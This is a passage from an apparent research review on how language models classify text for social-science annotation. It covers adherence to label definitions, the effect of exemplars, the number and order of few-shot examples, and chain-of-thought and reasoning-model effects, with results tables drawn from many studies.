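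The score of 0.08 probably understates the models' ability, because parts of the prompt still used the original label names, which contradicted the new ones. With neutral names, the same models scored 0.52, compared with 0.15 when they had only exemplars and no full definitions. Some original names remained in those prompts too, but the definitions clearly helped when the label's name didn't conflict with them.

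#### Larger models and wrong definitions

In *Do LLMs Adhere to Label Definitions?*, Mohammadi, Vedula and colleagues (2025) tried every assignment of definitions to labels on four datasets, with GPT-4 and three smaller models. They scored answers with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect classification and 0 for guessing. On HateXplain, GPT-4 scored 0.42 with the right assignment and averaged 0.27 with the wrong ones. Llama-3 fell from 0.21 to 0.17, Phi-3 fell from 0.20 to 0.06, and Mistral-7B stayed at 0.05.

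The size of these drops suggests that models do not generally put the prompt's definitions first, although Mohammadi and colleagues interpret the drops as evidence that they do. On a task about whether one sentence follows from another, GPT-4's score fell only from 0.83 to 0.74. With three equally common labels, a perfect classifier that always followed the wrong assignments would average −0.2. GPT-4 therefore used the labels' ordinary meanings most of the time on this familiar task.

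When the researchers replaced the definitions on this task with plainly false ones, GPT-4, unlike the smaller models, pointed out the conflict and declined to answer. Any score that counts a refusal as a failure to follow instructions would not show that the model had noticed the problem.

### Retrieved exemplars against definitions

Exemplars influenced a model's choice of label more than definitions did. Mishra and colleagues picked exemplars by retrieval, in which software finds the training texts most similar to each new text and adds them to the prompt with their labels. They used 8 exemplars for manifestos, 10 for protests and 20 for Pakistani violence. To test how much of the benefit required a language model, they also gave each text the most common label among the texts retrieved for it.

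| Weighted F1 on the test data | Mistral-7B, codebook only | Mistral-7B, codebook and retrieved exemplars | Neighbours' vote, no language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manifestos | 0.404 | 0.551 | 0.515 |
| US protests | 0.658 | 0.677 | 0.649 |
| Pakistani violence | 0.548 | 0.774 | 0.760 |

On manifestos, the exemplars raised Mistral's score by 0.147. The vote alone scored 0.111 above the codebook prompt, or about 75% of that gain. Across the development and test data for manifestos and Pakistani violence, the vote achieved 74% to 93% of the gain from exemplars. The gain on protests was too small for a meaningful percentage. Llama-3.3-70B beat the vote by about 0.05 on manifestos and Pakistani violence, where the gains were large, but did no better than the vote on protests.

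Mistral helped most when the neighbours disagreed. In the quarter of manifesto sentences where the two leading labels had the most similar support, Mistral was right 47.6% of the time and the neighbours' vote 28.9%. When all the neighbours had the same label, the vote was right 93.8% of the time and Mistral 83.1%. A large gain from retrieved examples can therefore come mostly from copying earlier annotators' decisions about similar texts, with little use of the definition.

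The researchers swapped two labels in the retrieved examples, leaving the texts unchanged, to see which source a model follows when the sources conflict. They then counted how many of the answers that had used either label switched to the other.

| Answers that switched with the exemplars | Mistral-7B, exemplars only | Mistral-7B, with original codebook | Llama-3.3-70B, exemplars only | Llama-3.3-70B, with original codebook |
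|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manifestos | 45% | 26% | 71% | 9% |
| US protests | 64% | 44% | 69% | 20% |
| Pakistani violence | 70% | 65% | 89% | 79% |

When the prompt contained only examples, the larger model followed the swapped labels more readily than the smaller one, as Wei and colleagues would have predicted. But including the original codebook also reduced this tendency more in the larger model, especially on manifestos and protests. The larger model seems to respond more strongly to both examples and the codebook. Part of the codebook's effect may come from its list of label names, which the examples-only prompt lacked.

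Exemplars can also get a model to apply definitions that have been moved to different labels. When every definition had been moved but the exemplars kept their old labels, Mistral's average score against the new definitions was between 0.02 and 0.03 on each dataset. Relabelling the same exemplars to match the new definitions raised it to between 0.49 and 0.70. Someone who revises a definition but keeps the old exemplars may therefore still get labels that fit the old definition.

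### Competing definitions of one concept

Scholars and data projects define protest, terrorism and hate speech differently, and each definition is defensible. In *Measuring Definition Sensitivity in LLM Annotation of Social Science Concepts*, Mamaev, Vergani and colleagues (2026) collected 25 definitions of six concepts and had three recent models label the same texts using each one. The models could answer INCLUDE, EXCLUDE or, if a text lacked a fact the definition required, INDETERMINATE.

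"Definition sensitivity" is the share of labels that differ between two competing definitions. Some labels would change with any rewording, so the "paraphrase floor" measures the share that differ between paraphrases of a definition that keep its rules the same. In the table, the first figure in each cell is the sensitivity and the second is the floor.

| Labels that changed (competing definition / paraphrase) | Gemma 4 31B | Qwen 3.6 27B | Claude Sonnet 5 |
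|---|---|---|---|
| Protest | 39.5% / 5.6% | 44.1% / 8.7% | 47.1% / 12.0% |
| Assassination | 53.7% / 11.7% | 40.3% / 15.2% | 48.6% / 12.1% |
| Terrorism | 41.1% / 13.8% | 22.1% / 10.9% | 38.8% / 13.9% |
| Hate speech | 3.4% / 1.6% | 5.0% / 2.2% | 2.9% / 1.4% |
| Climate contrarianism | 19.9% / 7.6% | 30.4% / 11.8% | 21.0% / 11.8% |
| Fake news | 17.2% / 9.7% | 14.3% / 4.9% | 61.0% / 22.2% |

A competing definition changed more labels than a paraphrase in every case. But the two highest figures, 61.0% and 22.2%, are unreliable. Sonnet received the texts in batches of up to 50, and on fake news it often gave a whole batch the same label. When the researchers reran one of these batches with the same prompt, all 50 labels changed. Without Sonnet's fake-news results, sensitivity ranges from 2.9% to 53.7% and the floor from 1.4% to 15.2%.

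The protest and assassination figures are high partly because the researchers deliberately included borderline texts, and they reused the assassination texts for terrorism. The hate speech texts were instead a random sample of online comments, and no model labelled more than 3.3% of them as hate speech under any definition. With so few positive labels, changing the definition could make little difference. The definitions from Davidson and colleagues and Founta and colleagues produced different labels for only 1.5% to 3.3% of the comments. A sample with more borderline posts might well give a much larger difference.

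Some of the changes can be traced to a particular clause in the definition. For example, all three models included a text about a dozen or so people protesting outside a high school when the definition required at least three participants. They excluded it when the definition required at least 50, and all three outputs gave that minimum as the reason.

#### Why the two sets of results differ

Mamaev and colleagues found that changing the definition could alter around half of the labels, while Mistral-7B followed reassigned definitions only 3% to 13% of the time. Part of the gap arises because the first figure includes any changed label, while the second includes only answers that match the reassigned definition. The rearranged codebooks also changed many of Mistral's answers, but mostly to labels that fit neither the original nor the reassigned definitions.

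The tasks were also very different. A stricter definition of protest still describes protests, so a model can apply it by adjusting its existing understanding of the word. With a rearranged codebook, the model has to call a protest something else. The models in the competing-definition test also answered INCLUDE or EXCLUDE, which have no ordinary meaning that a definition could contradict.

The gap could also be due to newer and better models, since neither team ran the other's test. But Casanova and colleagues found some evidence that the kind of definition matters even in the same models. They gave nine models, including Mistral-7B and Llama-3.3-70B, definitions from other datasets. Narrow definitions lowered the share of flagged texts by 7 to 12 percentage points, and the broadest raised it by 9 to 13. Although these figures are averages over all nine models, they suggest that models that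 resist a swap can still respond sensibly to a plausible alternative.

Accuracy was a poor indicator of a wrong definition. It ranged from 76.4% to 82.6% with the borrowed definitions, compared with 82.0% with the right one. The models' stated confidence hardly changed either, so it would not alert a user who had pasted in the wrong definition.

### Artificial swaps and ordinary use

A person given a codebook that labels peaceful gatherings "riot" might assume this was a mistake and keep using the word in its normal sense. If a model does the same, its labels could be what the writer intended, and GPT-4's refusal to answer was arguably the most useful response. He and colleagues point out that they didn't give their altered codebooks to human coders, so there is no human score to compare with the models' low ones.

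A swap also leaves the categories unchanged. As Mishra and colleagues acknowledge, it tests whether a model will attach an existing category to a new name, and gives little evidence of whether the model can learn a new boundary. Most real revisions move a boundary, for example by deciding whether a strike counts as a protest. An adherence rate of 3% to 13% on swaps therefore does not estimate how often a model follows an ordinary definition.

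Mamaev and colleagues ran a more relevant test, using a real revision of a definition. The Crowd Counting Consortium, which records protests in the United States, counted labour strikes and strikers' pickets under its 2021 definition but not under its 2024 one. The models labelled the same 3,249 texts under both. Gemma changed 264 labels from INCLUDE to EXCLUDE and 10 the other way, Qwen changed 284 and 8, and Sonnet 309 and 14. Changes this one-sided were almost certainly a response to the stricter rule rather than random instability. The researchers had no human labels for these texts, so they couldn't say how many strikes the models missed or how many genuine protests they wrongly excluded.

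## Experiments that vary the number of worked examples

Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, tested eight versions of GPT-3, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters. They gave each version no examples, one example, or as many as would fit in the prompt, usually 10 to 100. Averaged over 42 tasks, accuracy rose with model size in all three conditions, but it rose faster when the prompt contained examples. On SuperGLUE, a harder successor to GLUE, scores kept rising up to 32 examples per task. However, GPT-3 was weak at tasks that involve comparing two sentences, including paraphrase. On a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, the largest version scored 49.4% with examples, no better than guessing.

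None of these models had instruction tuning. Without exemplars, they had to work out what sort of continuation the writer wanted, which Brown and colleagues noted can be "unfairly hard" even for people. Exemplars made the task clear, and larger models were better at inferring it from them. An instruction-tuned model can usually infer the task from a one-line description. How much exemplars help it depends on what the description leaves out, and a more capable model may be able to fill in more of that itself.

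Results for the 780-million-parameter Flan-T5 fit this account. In *Large Language Models are Miscalibrated In-Context Learners* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2023), examples in the prompt raised the model's score on SST-2, which was part of its training, only from 94.7 to 95.2. They raised its score on hate speech from 37.1 to 40.1, but lowered it from 42.0 to 37.6 on SST-5, which asks for five grades of sentiment instead of two. Fine-tuning the model on a small labelled set brought its hate-speech score to 58.0, so the examples in the prompt gave only a small part of the improvement possible with labelled data.

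### No exemplars against four

*TextReasoningBench* (Guo, Zhang and Qin, 2026) compared prompts containing four examples with prompts containing none, using GPT-5.2 and the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-8B. It reported that adding examples typically raised GPT-5.2's score by 1% to 3% and often raised Qwen3-8B's by more than 10%. These percentages are relative to the score without examples, and they include results from prompts that asked for reasoning. The table gives the actual scores for prompts that asked only for a label.

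| Macro-F1 | GPT-5.2, none | GPT-5.2, four | Qwen3-8B, none | Qwen3-8B, four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics (AG News) | 87.9 | 88.5 | 78.3 | 86.0 |
| Question types (TREC-QC) | 92.6 | 93.4 | 81.8 | 78.3 |
| Sentiment (SST-2) | 95.3 | 96.0 | 92.9 | 93.8 |
| Irony (SemEval-2018) | 85.9 | 86.7 | 44.0 | 60.7 |
| Sarcasm (iSarcasmEval) | 75.0 | 76.0 | 32.0 | 42.3 |

GPT-5.2 gains about one point or less on every task. Qwen gains 10.3 points on sarcasm (32% of its starting score) and 16.6 points on irony (38%). Both models gain less than a point on sentiment.

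Even the small gain on sentiment may have come from exemplars reducing the number of answers without a valid label, rather than improving the models' judgment. SST-2 has two labels in nearly equal numbers, so accuracy and macro-F1 should be almost equal, and with four exemplars they are. Without exemplars, macro-F1 is higher than accuracy by 0.7 points for GPT-5.2 and 0.8 for Qwen. This happens when some answers contain no valid label, because such an answer lowers a class's recall but not its precision. The two scores imply that between 1.5% and 2% of the answers had no valid label. Among the rest, accuracy was already about 96.0% for GPT-5.2 and 93.8% for Qwen, the same as with four exemplars.

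Qwen's large gains on irony and sarcasm are weaker evidence about the effect of model size than they appear, because the exemplars partly corrected an unusual weakness on these tasks. Without exemplars, Qwen's accuracy on sarcasm was 32%, well below the 50% expected from random guessing, most likely because it labelled ordinary tweets as sarcastic. With four exemplars it reached 44%, still below chance. Llama-3.1-8B, a model of the same size, scored 62.1 on sarcasm and 70.2 on irony without exemplars.

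On TREC-QC, the model has to say whether a question asks for a person, a place, a number and so on. The loss there is 3.5 points, or 4.3% in relative terms. In accuracy, it comes to about 15 of the 500 questions. Guo and colleagues suspect that the model overfitted to the exemplars. The task has six labels, so four exemplars leave out at least two. But the exemplars raised Qwen's score on the same task by 10 points when it reasoned before answering, so they must have contained something useful. Guo and colleagues don't say how they chose or ordered the exemplars, and a different four might have given a different result.

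### From none to eight

*When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?* (Dwivedi and Soni, 2026) tested five models with six different numbers of examples. The task was to classify each of 200 AG News articles as world, sports, business, or science and technology.

| Macro-F1 by number of exemplars | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Flash Lite | 88.6 | 89.6 | 92.2 | 91.7 | 89.8 | 91.2 |
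| GPT-4o-mini | 84.5 | 82.5 | 87.5 | 87.1 | 89.1 | 89.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 52.5 | 86.5 | 86.6 | 84.2 | 83.5 | 55.3 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 87.7 | 69.5 | 82.0 | 70.4 | 74.6 | 69.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 90.7 | 75.7 | 63.5 | 71.5 | 78.5 | 78.1 |

Only Llama 3.1 8B improves by clearly more than chance would explain. Gemini and GPT-4o-mini improve by at most 3.6 and 5.2 points over their starting scores, and Dwivedi and Soni estimate that confirming gains of about that size would take at least 700 articles. Llama 4 Scout and Llama 3.3 70B do best with no examples.

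A single exemplar raised Llama 3.1 8B's score from 52.5 to 86.5, probably mostly by showing the model the answer format rather than teaching it the task. Guo and colleagues tested the same model on AG News without exemplars, and it scored 80.9. Their prompt required exactly one label from the list, in a fixed layout, and they allowed up to 512 tokens. Dwivedi and Soni also asked for only the category name, but they cut every answer off at 20 tokens, so a model that began with an explanation might have been cut off before it gave a label. GPT-4o-mini scored similarly in the two experiments (82.8 and 84.5), which suggests that the articles were about equally hard. A stricter output instruction could therefore have produced most of the gain from the first exemplar.

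The fall to 55.3 at eight exemplars is harder to explain. Dwivedi and Soni suggest that the longer prompt overwhelmed the model, but Llama 3.1 8B accepts up to 128,000 tokens, and eight news items take up a tiny part of that. The score is very close to the one without exemplars, so the same format problem may have come back.

Llama 3.3 70B scores 27 points lower with two exemplars than with none. The choice of test articles can't account for the drop, since the 95% intervals are 57 to 69 with two exemplars and 86 to 94 with none, but those intervals don't allow for the choice of exemplars. Dwivedi and Soni used one fixed pool and always sorted the exemplars by class. With two exemplars, at least two of the four topics had no example, and the score partly recovered at five and eight, when there were enough to cover every topic. The missing topics may explain part of the drop but not all of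 it, because Llama 3.1 8B did best with two exemplars. Some format errors may also remain even though the researchers corrected a fault in their parser, since the 70B model often wrote explanations that the 20-token limit could cut short.

The results show that a few examples can seriously harm performance in a particular set-up. They are a poor guide to how many examples a hate-speech prompt should have, because sorting news by topic is an easy task with well-known labels.

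### Sizes within one family

The effect of size is easier to see in closely related models. *A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* (Pietroń, Gampel and colleagues, 2025) tested five Llama models on sentences about eight disputed topics, such as nuclear energy and school uniforms. The models had to decide whether each sentence argued for a position, argued against it, or made no argument. The longer prompt contained one example of each label, from the same topic.

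| Accuracy | 1B | 3B | 8B | 70B (Llama 3.1) | 70B (Llama 3.3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No exemplars | 51.8 | 61.4 | 72.0 | 76.6 | 76.1 |
| Three exemplars | 55.1 | 57.6 | 61.9 | 75.1 | 73.9 |

Only the smallest model gained. The 8-billion-parameter model lost the most, about 10 points, and the two largest lost about 2 points each. These results don't fit the pattern that Brown and colleagues found. They don't fit a simple reversal of it either, because the losses shrink again at 70 billion parameters. Llama 3.3 70B lost only 2.2 points here, which suggests that its collapse on news topics was specific to that experiment.

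Pietroń and colleagues think that three sentences were too few to represent the range of arguments in the data. Another possible cause, which they didn't test, is the mix of labels. More than half of the sentences in the full dataset contain no argument, but a prompt with one example of each label may suggest that all three are equally common.

### What exemplars add

A sentence in the prompt can usually convey the labels and the answer format as well as worked examples do, so a model that already answers in the right format gains nothing from seeing them in the examples.

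Exemplars can also change how often a model uses each label. *Supervision versus Demonstration-Based In-Context Learning for Multiword Expression Classification* (2026) tests models on recognising phrases like "take a walk", in which the noun carries most of the meaning. Without exemplars, models tended to answer "no" to everything. A prompt with positive and negative exemplars for several verbs largely corrected this, and two of the three models reached 84% to 86% accuracy. The third, Llama 3.1 8B, then answered "yes" too often.

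The same thing probably happened in Krishna Kumar's test on Quora questions, where examples nearly doubled the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B. Calling every pair a match would score about 37%, and the model scored 40.6% without examples, so it seems to have called nearly every pair a match. Newer experiments on the number of examples have mostly not tested paraphrase. *The Order Effect* (2025) used the paraphrase dataset MRPC with and without examples, but to test whether the order of the two sentences matters.

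Finally, examples can show where the boundary between two labels lies. A model that already follows the answer format and doesn't favor one label needs only this last benefit, but a few random examples may not provide it. Four film reviews drawn at random will mostly be clearly positive or clearly negative, and GPT-5.2 already labels those correctly.

Even large models have gained a lot from examples when classifying hate speech in less familiar languages. *AfriHate* (Muhammad, Abdulmumin and colleagues, 2025) collected tweets in 15 African languages, which native speakers labelled as hateful, abusive or neutral. Five examples raised the scores of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B by about 20 points, and further examples added little. Twenty examples raised GPT-4o's score from 61.9 to 70.8. Classifying these tweets depends on local knowledge that a model may lack. The Hausa word "aboki", for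 instance, means "friend" in northern Nigeria but can be an insult in the south. The mix of labels is also hard to guess, since fewer than 5% of the tweets in Twi, a Ghanaian language, are neutral. The gains therefore don't show whether the examples taught the models where the boundaries between labels lie or how common each label is.

Worked examples can also help small models classify hate speech. *From BERT to Qwen* (2025) reports that they substantially improved the performance of lightweight Qwen and Gemma models. The benefit seems to depend more on whether the examples contain something the model lacks than on the model's size.

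### Which exemplars, how many and in what order

Correctly labelled exemplars can lower accuracy. In *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026) gave models 32 exemplars for SST-2 and replaced between a quarter and all of them with edited versions. A typical edit turned "I can say" into "I can't say" in a sentence praising a film, and changed the label from positive to negative so that it stayed correct. Over 100 random draws, accuracy on ordinary reviews fell, in some cases below the score with no exemplars, and the drop was larger for smaller models.

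Qiu and colleagues repeated the task instruction with every exemplar and, as a control, replaced exemplars with neutral statements such as "The sun rises in the east." They concluded that the models hadn't simply lost track of the task. In their explanation, a prompt full of negated sentences makes reversing the sentiment look like part of the rule. Using exemplars to teach hard cases may therefore reduce accuracy on easy ones if the prompt contains only hard cases.

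Exemplars from a different kind of text can also lower accuracy. In *LAMUS* (2026), Llama-3-8B's accuracy on legal arguments fell from 67.2% with no exemplars to 53.9% with 100. The exemplars described generic legal situations, while the test sentences came from Texas criminal courts, and the researchers attribute the drop to this mismatch. They didn't test 100 exemplars from Texas, so the prompt's length could also have contributed.

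Matching the examples to each text avoids that problem, but adding more soon stops helping. *Large Language Models for Biomedical Article Classification* (2026) tested up to four examples, chosen for their similarity to the article. Each one helped less than the one before, and the fourth added nothing. For Bengali hate speech, *PromptGuard at BLP-2025 Task 1* (2025) compared 3, 7, 10, 16 and 20 examples per label, and three worked best.

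The broadest comparison of how many examples to give and how to choose them is *The Few-shot Dilemma* (Tang, Tuncel and colleagues, 2025). It tested seven instruction-tuned models on sorting software requirements into those that describe what a program does and those that describe qualities such as security. The models were given up to 160 examples, chosen at random, by similarity of meaning, or by shared words (with rare words counting for more). Choosing by shared words worked best for six of the seven models.

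With exemplars chosen that way, GPT-4o, GPT-3.5-turbo, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-4B peaked at roughly 5 to 20 exemplars and then slowly declined. DeepSeek-V3, by far the largest model of known size, levelled off. Llama-3.2-3B got worse from the start, but Mistral-7B kept improving. The smallest model handled long prompts worst, but among the others size doesn't predict the best number of exemplars. Llama-3.1-8B declined slowly here, whereas in Dwivedi and Soni's experiment it collapsed suddenly at eight exemplars.

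Tang and colleagues also shuffled the order of the random exemplars, and the average result stayed below that of the matched ones. Order can still matter a great deal in a single prompt. Earlier research they review found that reordering the same exemplars could take a model from near the best known result to guessing, though larger models generally varied less. It also found that mixing the classes works better than grouping exemplars by class, as Dwivedi and Soni did. A fair test of whether eight exemplars are worse than two would therefore need several draws and orders of exemplars at each number.

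## Experiments that ask the model to reason before it labels

Prompts also commonly ask the model to reason before answering, often with the phrase "Let's think step by step". This request adds no information about the task, so any effect on the label must come from the text the model writes before giving it.

Reasoning before labelling can help a model notice a cue it would otherwise miss. One review in SST-2 says that a film "doesn't bother being as cloying or preachy as equivalent evangelical Christian movies". In tests by Guo and colleagues, a model that answered directly labelled this review negative, perhaps because of the words "cloying" and "preachy". Step-by-step reasoning produced the correct label, positive. But reasoning can also turn a correct first judgement into a wrong one. Huang and Wang (2026), in *Task Complexity Matters*, found that on clearly positive reviews, models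 often mentioned a minor fault, such as a weak subplot, and occasionally ended with the wrong label.

Reasoning before labelling can also either help or hurt when a model classifies hate speech. A survey, *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026), gives the example "He's one of those people". A model might reason that the phrase refers to a minority group and implies that its members are undesirable, and so label the sentence hateful. In an argument about immigration, that label could well be right, and a model that answered directly might miss the insult. But the sentence names no group, and if the speaker meant people who talk in the cinema, the label is wrong because the model's reasoning added a target that isn't in the text.

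### Early experiments on reasoning and model size

Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, showed models examples of reasoning instead of only asking them to reason. They wrote out solutions to eight school mathematics problems as exemplars and compared them with exemplars that gave only the answers, using models of 350 million to 540 billion parameters. The worked solutions helped only models with around 100 billion parameters or more. Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical reasoning and did worse than with answer-only exemplars.

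The benefit also depended on the problem. The worked solutions more than doubled the scores of the largest GPT-3 and PaLM models on a hard set of word problems, but made very little difference or lowered the score on problems that take a single step. Deciding whether a film review is positive is arguably closer to a single-step problem.

Wei and colleagues also ran two controls. In one, the model wrote a row of dots instead of reasoning, and in the other it gave its reasoning after the answer. Both did about as well as the ordinary prompt, so the gain came from what the reasoning contained and from its position before the answer.

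In the same year, Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues found that adding explanations to the example answers in a prompt also helped only the largest models they tested. These size thresholds are out of date. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that chain-of-thought works in progressively smaller models, partly because developers now train models on reasoning.

Even in 2022, model size did not fully explain whether explanations helped. *The Unreliability of Explanations in Few-shot Prompting for Textual Reasoning* (Ye and Durrett, 2022) tested four models on a task that resembles paraphrase, in which the model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. The prompts contained 32 examples, with or without written explanations.

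| Accuracy on sentence pairs | Labels only | Explanation, then label | Label, then explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | 44.0 | 39.3 | 43.4 |
| GPT-3 | 43.3 | 40.4 | 48.7 |
| InstructGPT | 56.8 | 41.8 | 59.4 |
| text-davinci-002 | 69.1 | 75.6 | 69.4 |

Explaining before labelling lowered accuracy in three of the four models, by 15 points in InstructGPT. Only text-davinci-002 gained, and that gain is uncertain because its score varied by several points between sets of prompt examples. It gained clearly, from 72.0 to 86.9, on a question-answering task that required combining two facts. OPT and GPT-3 have 175 billion parameters, and Wei and colleagues presumed that text-davinci-002 had the same number, so the difference between these models probably comes from training. Ye and Durrett could not identify the cause because OpenAI had published too little about text-davinci-002.

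In *To CoT or not to CoT?*, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) collected 1,218 comparisons of prompting with and without reasoning from 110 papers. Reasoning raised scores by an average of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On all other tasks, including text classification such as sentiment and hate speech detection, the average score was 56.8 with reasoning and 56.1 without.

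Sprague and colleagues also ran their own tests on 20 datasets, none of them for sentiment or hate speech. On MMLU, a broad exam-style test, as much as 95% of the gain from reasoning came from questions where an equals sign appeared in the question or the model's output. They concluded that reasoning mainly helps a model carry out a series of formal steps and keep track of the results. Most sentiment and hate-speech decisions involve no such steps, so if they are right, reasoning should help little with those decisions.

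### Seven strategies on ordinary classification

*TextReasoningBench*, by Guo and colleagues, which also supplied some of the evidence on exemplars, tested this directly by comparing seven strategies on five datasets, without exemplars and with random sampling. The abstract mentions ten models, but the results cover nine (four small and five large). Guo and colleagues report running each combination five times.

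The first strategy is to ask only for a label, and the second adds "Let's think step by step". Self-consistency samples several chains of reasoning and takes a majority vote. Tree-of-thought branches into alternative steps, scores them and follows the best branch, while graph-of-thought also lets branches merge. Bagging of cues collects several short, independent pieces of reasoning and combines their conclusions. Long chain-of-thought allows up to 2,048 tokens instead of 512.

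The next table gives the SST-2 results for one small and one large model. The token counts are approximate and were calculated from the published efficiency scores, which are macro-F1 divided by the number of tokens used.

| SST-2 | Qwen3-8B, macro-F1 | Qwen3-8B, tokens per review | GPT-5.2, macro-F1 | GPT-5.2, tokens per review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label only | 92.9 | 180 | 95.3 | 130 |
| Chain-of-thought | 90.6 | 200 | 95.3 | 250 |
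| Self-consistency | 91.9 | 710 | 95.5 | 1,200 |
| Tree-of-thought | 82.8 | 2,600 | 95.9 | 1,700 |
| Graph-of-thought | 91.3 | 1,100 | 95.6 | 1,700 |
| Bagging of cues | 93.8 | 130 | 95.6 | 420 |
| Long chain-of-thought | 92.5 | 280 | 95.8 | 300 |

For GPT-5.2, the best and worst strategies scored less than a point apart, although tree-of-thought used about 13 times as many tokens as asking for a label. For Qwen3-8B, plain chain-of-thought lowered the score by 2.3 points and tree-of-thought lowered it by 10. Tree-of-thought also lowered the score of a larger model, DeepSeek-V3.2, from 94.0 to 83.7 on the same reviews. Across the whole experiment, Guo and colleagues report that many strategies used 10 to 100 times as many tokens as the plain prompt.

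The paper reports that chain-of-thought and self-consistency typically improve large models' results by 1% to 3%. The individual scores for chain-of-thought look weaker. It raised macro-F1 in 15 of the 25 combinations of large model and dataset and lowered it in 10, with an average gain of about 0.5 points. Without DeepSeek-V3.2, which gained on all five datasets, the average is slightly negative. On SST-2, chain-of-thought changed the large models' scores by between −1.0 and +0.1 points. Self-consistency had a larger average gain, of about one point.

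In small models, chain-of-thought prompting changed results most on sarcasm and irony. It raised macro-F1 on sarcasm from 32.0 to 53.0 for Qwen3-8B and from 28.6 to 47.3 for Gemma-3-4B, which Guo and colleagues take as evidence that reasoning helps with implied meaning. But without reasoning, both models' accuracy was far below chance, while Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 77.5% to 56.2% when it reasoned first. With reasoning, all four small models were between 50% and 59% accurate on this two-label task. So reasoning may have changed how readily these models called a tweet sarcastic, without making them much better at recognising sarcasm.

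Some of the errors look like reasonable answers that break a dataset's conventions. All four small models did worse with chain-of-thought on TREC-QC, where the task is to classify questions by type. The correct label for "Who was Abraham Lincoln?" is "human", which was the direct answer. Reasoning first led to "description", which is sensible because an answer to the question would describe someone.

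There are two reasons to be cautious about this experiment. For GPT-5.2 and Gemini-2.5-Flash, several of the elaborate strategies show exactly zero spread across runs on every dataset. Guo and colleagues attribute this to the models being stronger, but five runs with random sampling are unlikely to give identical results, and it seems more likely that these strategies were run only once. They also don't say whether they had switched off Qwen3-8B's built-in reasoning. When asked only for a label, Qwen3-8B used about 180 tokens per film review, compared with about 36 for Gemma-3-4B, and asking it to reason added only about a tenth. It may therefore have been reasoning in both conditions.

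### Models with built-in reasoning

Many recent models reason without being asked to. Developers train them, usually with reinforcement learning, to write a long passage called a thinking trace before the visible reply. Some models let the user turn this off. According to *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization* (2026), turning reasoning off does not change the model's parameters. The prompt template inserts an empty reasoning block, and the model goes straight to its answer. Researchers can therefore compare the same model with and without reasoning.

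Huang and Wang ran such an experiment on sentiment classification with seven models. They used IMDB film reviews with two labels, Amazon product reviews with five, and GoEmotions, where the model chooses one of 27 emotions. In both modes, they prompted the model for a label and a brief explanation.

| Change in F1 with thinking on, no exemplars | IMDB (2 labels) | Amazon (5 labels) | GoEmotions (27 labels) |
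|---|---|---|---|
| Granite 3.3 2B | +0.1 | −10.2 | −6.1 |
| Granite 3.3 8B | −0.9 | −2.5 | +2.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | +0.5 | −6.0 | +1.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | −0.5 | +6.8 | +2.6 |
| Qwen3-14B | +1.6 | +4.2 | +6.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | +0.5 | −0.7 | +6.9 |
| Magistral 24B | +2.1 | +12.2 | +16.0 |

Thinking made almost no difference to two-way sentiment classification, where every model already scored about 95 or more without it, and it made each answer 2.5 to 12 times slower. On the 27-emotion task, it helped six of the seven models, and in the Qwen3 family the gain rose with size, from 1.1 points at 4 billion parameters to 6.9 at 32 billion. This is some of the better evidence that larger models benefit more from reasoning, but the pattern holds for only one of the three datasets. On Amazon reviews, thinking lowered the scores of the 4- and 32-billion-parameter models and raised those of the two in between.

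Huang and Wang attribute the pattern to the number of labels, because distinguishing disappointment from sadness requires more reasoning than distinguishing praise from complaint. Their explanation is plausible, but the three datasets also differ in subject and style.

Their main result, a loss of up to 19.9 points on two-way sentiment, is a misleading measure of reasoning's effect because it compares DeepSeek-R1, which always reasons, with a different model, DeepSeek-V3, on which R1 is based. R1 scored 78.0 without examples but 99.3 with them, the same as V3's best score. Since the gap disappears when R1 sees a few examples, it is more likely to come from something like the answer format than from poor judgment of sentiment.

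#### Asking a reasoning model for reasons

When a prompt asks an ordinary model for a rationale before the label, that rationale is the only reasoning the model writes before labelling. A reasoning model has already written a thinking trace before its visible reply, so the requested rationale is a second account and may just restate the trace. Comparing "label only" with "explain first" in a reasoning model therefore measures the effect of the second account and gives little evidence about whether reasoning helps.

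Vamvourellis and Mehta (2025), in *Reasoning or Overthinking*, made this comparison on 4,845 sentences of financial news, labelled positive, negative or neutral. Unlike GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, o3-mini has built-in reasoning. The table covers the sentences on which all the human annotators agreed.

| Macro-F1 | Label only | Short reasoning first | Long reasoning first | Label, then explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
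| GPT-4o | 89.5 | 84.1 | 86.6 | 86.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.0 | 77.6 | 79.9 | 83.0 |
| o3-mini | 79.7 | 77.6 | 78.4 | 82.5 |

Asking for short reasoning lowered GPT-4.1's score by more than 11 points but o3-mini's by only about two, as one would expect if o3-mini was reasoning anyway. GPT-4.1's score fell by only about five points on the sentences that annotators disagreed about most. Reasoning therefore did the most harm where people found the answer obvious, which fits the idea that reasoning can undo a correct first reading.

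In the last column, GPT-4.1 gives its label before its explanation, so the explanation can't affect the label, yet the score still falls by six points. Just asking for an explanation must have changed how the model labelled the sentences, so about half of the loss from short reasoning may not come from the reasoning.

A small test on clinical texts also suggests that reasoning models gain little from being asked to reason step by step. In *The Knowledge-Reasoning Dissociation* (2025), the request lowered o3's accuracy by 0.5 percentage points, did not change Gemini 2.5's and raised DeepSeek R1's by 5 points. The test had only 40 items, so none of these differences is strong evidence of an effect.

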